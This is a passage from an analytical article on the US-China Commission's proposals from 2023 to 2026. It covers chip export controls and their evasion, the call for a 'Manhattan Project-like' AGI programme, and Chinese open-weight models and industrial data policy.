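By then the software company may have won a PLA contract and used the same processors for it, or sold them to a reseller with a military customer. The original application could still have been entirely truthful. Sometimes a company can use advanced chips without acquiring them. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, on the Entity List since 2019, reportedly trained its AI models by renting time on cloud servers with advanced Nvidia chips.

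BIS can then add the software company to the Entity List, but the company will already have received the first shipment. Hull said that in practice BIS almost always used listings to punish past conduct, although the rules also allow it to act on a risk. The company can also get around a listing by buying through an affiliate or changing its name and address. The Commission had suggested a partial solution in 2020, when it asked that American sanctions on a Chinese organisation also cover its parent.

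In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for the most advanced AI chips sold to anyone in China, so exporters of those chips no longer had to predict which customers would work for the PLA.

The same rules also restricted chip-making equipment, but many machines can make both older chips, which the rules allowed, and advanced ones, which they did not. The analyst Dylan Patel argued that equipment companies were therefore still selling China nearly every tool they offered. According to the Commission, a factory could often still buy such machines by saying they were for an older production line, and inspectors had little capacity to check. Douglas Fuller, who studies China's chip industry, at first doubted that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, could make many usable advanced chips, but changed that assessment in September 2023 after industry insiders said that Chinese factories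 were still obtaining the equipment.

### The Commission's proposals in 2023

In November 2023 the Commission concluded that export controls on China had grown substantially but faced "significant obstacles to enforcement". Of the 611 China-based entries on the Entity List that July, BIS had added 525 since January 2018. It had made much less progress on the "emerging and foundational" technologies that the 2018 law required it to identify. It had named no foundational technologies, and in May 2022 it announced that it would stop trying to name them. This slow progress also limited what CFIUS could review.

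The Commission asked Congress to hold hearings on a single export licensing system. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods and the State Department licenses weapons, each with its own list. A single system could combine the two departments' information about a buyer and spare companies some paperwork. Bartholomew said in an interview for Roll Call's *China commission calls for stronger tech export controls* that a simpler process would give companies more certainty and make dangerous exports less likely. The Commission did not specify which technologies the system should cover or which department should run it. In 2025 it went further and proposed a single body for export controls and sanctions.

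A merger could help with shell companies if one department knows something about a buyer that the other does not. It would do little about a civilian buyer that is truthful at the time of sale but takes a PLA contract two years later. More checks after delivery would address that case better, and they require staff and access more than reorganisation.

Another proposal was a public database of organisations with ties to China's military, which Export Compliance Daily (2023) said would help American companies comply with the rules. It would be most useful before a sale, when an exporter is trying to identify the customer.

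The Commission also asked the Government Accountability Office to report within 180 days on whether the new chip controls were working and to update the report every year. The request was sensible because analysts disagreed about how much equipment was getting past the controls, and BIS checked few shipments.

The Commission asked Congress to let CFIUS review foreign deals that could harm American competitiveness or help another country become technologically self-sufficient. This revived part of its 2017 request for an economic test, which Congress had left out of the 2018 law. The change would again raise the problem of distinguishing national security threats from ordinary commercial competition, which military-civil fusion makes harder. Bartholomew told Roll Call it remained to be seen whether the United States could slow China's military advances without halting broader economic ties.

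## Advanced AI, chips and data, 2024–2026

Through 2023 the Commission mostly looked for ways to keep American technology from reaching the PLA. From 2024 to 2026 it also considered how the United States could stay ahead in AI, and how to respond to Chinese AI that relied less on American suppliers.

### The February 2024 hearing

The Commission began its 2024 work on 1 February with a hearing on emerging technologies. Co-chair Jacob Helberg said in the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) that "parity means the West is losing" and argued for dominance. He reasoned that China has four times as many people as the United States, so with American levels of productivity it could have four times the economic output and perhaps four times the military. The Commission had reported in 2017 that the two countries were at parity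 in AI.

The calculation is valid for a whole economy, but AI is only one influence on productivity. Helberg's military examples were more direct. He said AI could find weaknesses in software, spot tanks in satellite images and anticipate an opponent's response. The other co-chair, Michael Wessel, returned to an older concern that Western money and technology had often helped the Chinese Communist Party without the providers realising it.

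On the military panel, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security discussed the PLA's use of AI. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND discussed how the PLA might use generative AI in online influence campaigns, and Edward Parker, also of RAND, discussed quantum technology. On the commercial panel, Ngor Luong reviewed investment in Chinese AI, the institutions behind it and the effect of President Biden's 2023 order on outbound investment, according to CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*. None of the three panels was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subject of the Commission's top recommendation nine months later.

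### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme

In November 2024 the Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to acquire artificial general intelligence. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence procurement system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

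The Commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched a competent person would meet the first standard but not the second, so the definition leaves unclear when the programme would have succeeded.

The main reason for urgency was first-mover advantage. The Commission argued in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power in its favour. For AGI, the argument was that a system able to do research could help build its successor, so a short lead might grow. Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

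The journalist Garrison Lovely objected within days that the report did not support that statement. AGI came up only a handful of times in its 793 pages, always where the Commission recommended that the United States race to build it. The Commission had plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but that evidence does not show that Beijing has chosen AGI as its goal or is spending on it at the scale of a crash programme.

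In April 2026, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese policymakers were working on every layer of AI, from chips to applications. Chan said their goal was to use AI, "not to achieve AGI". This testimony was about the government's goal, so a Chinese company could still be pursuing AGI for its own reasons.

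The closest thing to a reply from the Commission is *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper published a few weeks before Chan testified. Luong, who had joined the Commission's staff, noted that the Chinese term usually translated as "artificial general intelligence" refers to broadly capable AI and does not imply that the AI equals human intelligence. Beijing's plans tie such AI to goals such as higher factory productivity. But Luong also reported that many Chinese researchers see robots and other machines that act in the physical world as a likely route to AGI. China's draft 15th Five-Year Plan calls for exploring "development pathways" for general AI.

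Luong's account fits Chan's better than Helberg's. It describes interest in AGI and a possible route to it, but the spending and official targets are for applying AI. The Commission reported that its vice chair, Mike Kuiken, warned after a 2026 trip to China that Beijing was building AI infrastructure quickly. Data centres serve either purpose, so their construction does not show which one Beijing is prioritising. If Chan is right, an American crash programme could push Beijing into an AGI race it had not yet joined.

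The nearest American equivalent so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It brings 17 national laboratories together with companies and universities to work on scientific discovery, energy and national security, but it has no mandate to build AGI.

The 2024 report also made more ordinary proposals on export controls. The Commission wanted more resources for BIS and a senior official to seek allied support for the controls, according to Export Compliance Daily. It also asked that BIS notify congressional committees when it licensed exports to companies on the Entity List. With such notices, Congress would have learned of decisions like the 113 Huawei licences soon after they were made.

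### One agency for controls and sanctions

In November 2025 the Commission asked Congress to consider creating a single "economic statecraft entity" to run the trade and financial restrictions that the United States uses against other countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, it would absorb at least BIS, the Treasury office that administers financial sanctions, the State Department office that helps other governments with export controls, and the Pentagon agency that reviews technology exports for military risk. The Commission justified the merger by citing China's "systematic and persistent evasion" of American rules.

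This went further than the 2023 idea of a unified licensing system, because licensing officers would also share information with the officials who run sanctions. But a merger could weaken the checks between departments. The Pentagon can now object to a licence that the Commerce Department favours, and after a merger that dispute could become an internal matter that Congress never hears about. BIS was still issuing rules as part of the Commerce Department in November 2026.

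In January 2026 the administration loosened its policy on licensing advanced AI chips for sale to China. BIS had reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the exporter gave a strong reason to approve. It now decides case by case for chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 falls below those limits, though it is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously designed for the Chinese market.

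The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses. Re-exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so a company that has its chips made in Taiwan must first bring them to the United States, where American officials can inspect them. The administration also arranged to collect a 25 per cent fee from exporters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

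The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress control over exports of the most powerful AI chips to adversary countries. Committee approval is only an early step in the legislative process.

In June 2026 *The New York Times* reported on procurement documents showing that the PLA had tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips both before and after the United States restricted them. The intended users included units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. The PLA kept seeking Nvidia chips even as it used more Huawei processors, which suggests that Chinese substitutes were still not good enough. The case resembles the Tianhe problem of 2015, but the evidence is better because the documents name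 a military buyer. They show attempted purchases, so the PLA may have received fewer chips than it sought.

### Factories as a source of AI data

*Two Loops* challenged the assumption that restricting chips is the best way to restrain Chinese AI. Luong described two cycles that reinforce each other. In the first, Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Other developers adapt the models, and the laboratories learn from the results. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

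The second cycle takes place in factories. A manufacturer adapts a small open-weight model to a task such as finding faulty parts. Cameras on the production line record new examples, which engineers use to improve the model. The factory can then give the model more work, which produces more data. A model this small runs on modest chips, so a ban on the most advanced ones hardly affects it.

Luong concluded that export controls affect the first cycle but have little effect on the second. Her figures support the claim about the first. The largest American model in her comparison, xAI's Grok 4, took about 33 times as much computing to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Chinese laboratories had still narrowed the performance gap, partly through more efficient designs.

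The evidence for the second cycle is thinner. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved a little over $140,000 a year. That is useful for one factory but does not show advantages compounding across an economy. Pictures of faults on one production line may be of little help on another. Luong also quoted Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, who described China's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Luong relied too on signs from 2025 that ever-larger models were bringing smaller gains, but the rapid progress of the largest models in 2026 has made that evidence less convincing.

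Even so, the paper identified a real limit of export controls, which can block chip sales but cannot stop a Chinese factory from filming its own production line. Luong therefore suggested mostly domestic measures: more deployment of AI in American manufacturing, perhaps through something like the Genesis Mission, and American work on technical standards. This is close to Thea Lee's argument at the 2019 hearing that the United States had neglected its own industry.

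The Commission made data the subject of its hearing on 30 April 2026, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (USCC, 2026). The seven witnesses included Edward You, who had warned about genetic data as an FBI agent in 2017. A commissioner opened the hearing by describing data as both a driver of growth for Chinese leaders and a tool for controlling information in support of military objectives (USCC, 2026).

*The People's Republic of Data*, a USCC staff brief published in August 2026, examined the economic side of China's data policy. China had made data a formal factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. It later let companies record data as an asset in their accounts, and it set up exchanges where they could sell it. According to the brief, Beijing was seeking business and industrial data unavailable on the open internet. The brief also reported that data quality was poor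 and that private companies were reluctant to take part.

Chen (2026), in *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage*, reported for Reuters that data from China's industrial robots could help the country develop robot software for both commercial and military use. Suppose a car factory sells recordings of its robots' movements to a defence company on a state-backed exchange. No American technology would need to change hands, so neither BIS nor CFIUS would have anything to review. This route is plausible, but the brief described only a potential advantage, and a robot trained to weld car doors would need much more training to be useful on a battlefield.

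### The November 2026 report

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* covers data in Chapter 7, "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", and AI in Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty". Chapter 8 describes China's attempt to control the AI "stack", the layers of technology from chip-making through processors and software to models and applications. Of the report's 30 recommendations, those on chips, open-weight models and data relate most directly to technology transfer.

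The Commission proposed amending the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to make companies selling advanced AI chips to China certify that the sale did not take manufacturing or AI capacity the United States needed, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). The certificate would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into a finished unit.

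BIS had already included an "America First" certification in its January policy. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee where Chan testified, welcomed the certification but warned that Chinese orders could still divert scarce memory from American companies. The Commission's version would address part of that concern and would be harder for a later administration to drop. It would protect American supply, but it would not address the risk that a buyer later works for the PLA.

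The Commerce Department addressed a different gap that month with a rule on remote access to advanced American AI technology. iFlytek had reportedly trained its models through such access. A certificate attached to a sale cannot prevent this if the buyer is a data-centre operator in a third country, so the two measures complement each other. The Commerce rule comes closer to the original problem of military-civil fusion because it concerns who uses the chips.

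BIS issued the rule during a scandal over Nvidia's sales. A *Fortune* article, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), said that $10 billion worth of restricted chips had reached Chinese competitors and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. The article also argued, much as Luong had, that stopping this flow of chips would not fix a deeper problem of competitiveness.

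Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, was published on 2 December and took a different view. It placed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, at the centre of the debate over controls. If that process decides who leads, large stocks of advanced chips matter a great deal and remote access to them is a serious loophole. If factory data matters more, as Luong argued, strict chip controls will achieve less. Goujon and Reynolds expected Washington to settle somewhere between bargaining with Beijing over chips and enforcing the controls strictly.

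The Commission's concern about open-weight models was technology coming into the United States. It proposed independent security assessments and time-limited authorisation before anyone uses Chinese models for designated purposes, such as critical infrastructure, national security or work with sensitive personal data. It also wanted developers to disclose which model their product is built on. Without disclosure, a hospital that buys scheduling software may not know that it runs on a Chinese model.

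Two days later, the Republican chairs of two House committees went further. In a report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight alternatives. The Commission's approach would allow a model that passes its tests. China might also reduce the supply of its models itself. In November, the Commission reported that Beijing had proposed restricting exports of its most advanced AI models.

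The Commission proposed an "American Data Initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data and recognises it as an asset, which borrows something from the Chinese system that the Commission had studied. It also proposed that private data brokers be allowed to sell or share personal information only with the consumer's consent. Even with consent, they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. Congress had already banned many sales of sensitive data to such buyers in 2024, so the broader consent rule appears to be the larger change. Neither proposal would affect the industrial data that Chinese companies collect in China.

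### What became of the term "military-civil fusion"

In 2019 the Commission put "military-civil fusion" in the titles of a hearing and a chapter. The phrase is not in the titles of the six hearings listed in the USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) or the ten chapters in 2026. "Fuse" in the title of Chapter 7 most likely refers to combining datasets. The phrase still appears in the evidence, however. Joseph Lin (2026), who runs the cyber company Twenty, cited Kania and Laskai's study of fusion in written testimony for the April hearing.

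The idea behind military-civil fusion persists under broader names. The USCC's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025) describes an "industrial commons", a shared base of skills, suppliers and technology that Chinese policy had built the way other countries build roads. It uses "flywheel" for a process in which progress in one industry speeds up progress in the next. The August brief on data paired economic growth with intelligence collection and military capabilities, and the subtitle of Chapter 7 pairs "assets" with "ammunition".

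The change in vocabulary from "military-civil fusion" to "industrial commons" affects policy. BIS can list companies that take part in military-civil fusion, but an industrial commons has no members to list. If any strong civilian industry may help the PLA, the natural response is to restrict or compete with whole sectors, and evidence about a particular company's military contracts matters less. The House report on Chinese models stayed closer to the older focus on individual companies, with an annex on Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the PLA's cyber force.

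### How Beijing regards the Commission

A Commission delegation led by Kuiken visited China in late July 2026, the first such trip in seven years. Kuiken complained afterwards of a cool reception and said many of the meetings the delegation requested did not take place. Kuiken and the Commission's chair, Randall Schriver, later spoke publicly about China's growing confidence and the spread of electric vehicles and solar power there.

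The nationalist news site Guancha gave a Chinese view of the visit in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article about the August data brief. The site called the Commission hawkish, accused it of hyping China's use of data, and described Kuiken's complaint as baffling. Guancha does not speak officially for the Chinese state, but it works within limits the state sets.

The same article quoted Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that China sees the Commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. The Commission's reports had called for closer scrutiny of China's supply chains, AI and scientific cooperation, so from Beijing's point of view, letting technology executives talk frankly to commissioners was risky and offered little in return.

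That caution is understandable, since an executive's remark about a military customer could be used in a recommendation for new restrictions. It also makes the Commission rely more on published plans, procurement notices and American witnesses, and it is hard to tell from any of these whether a Chinese company has turned the military down.
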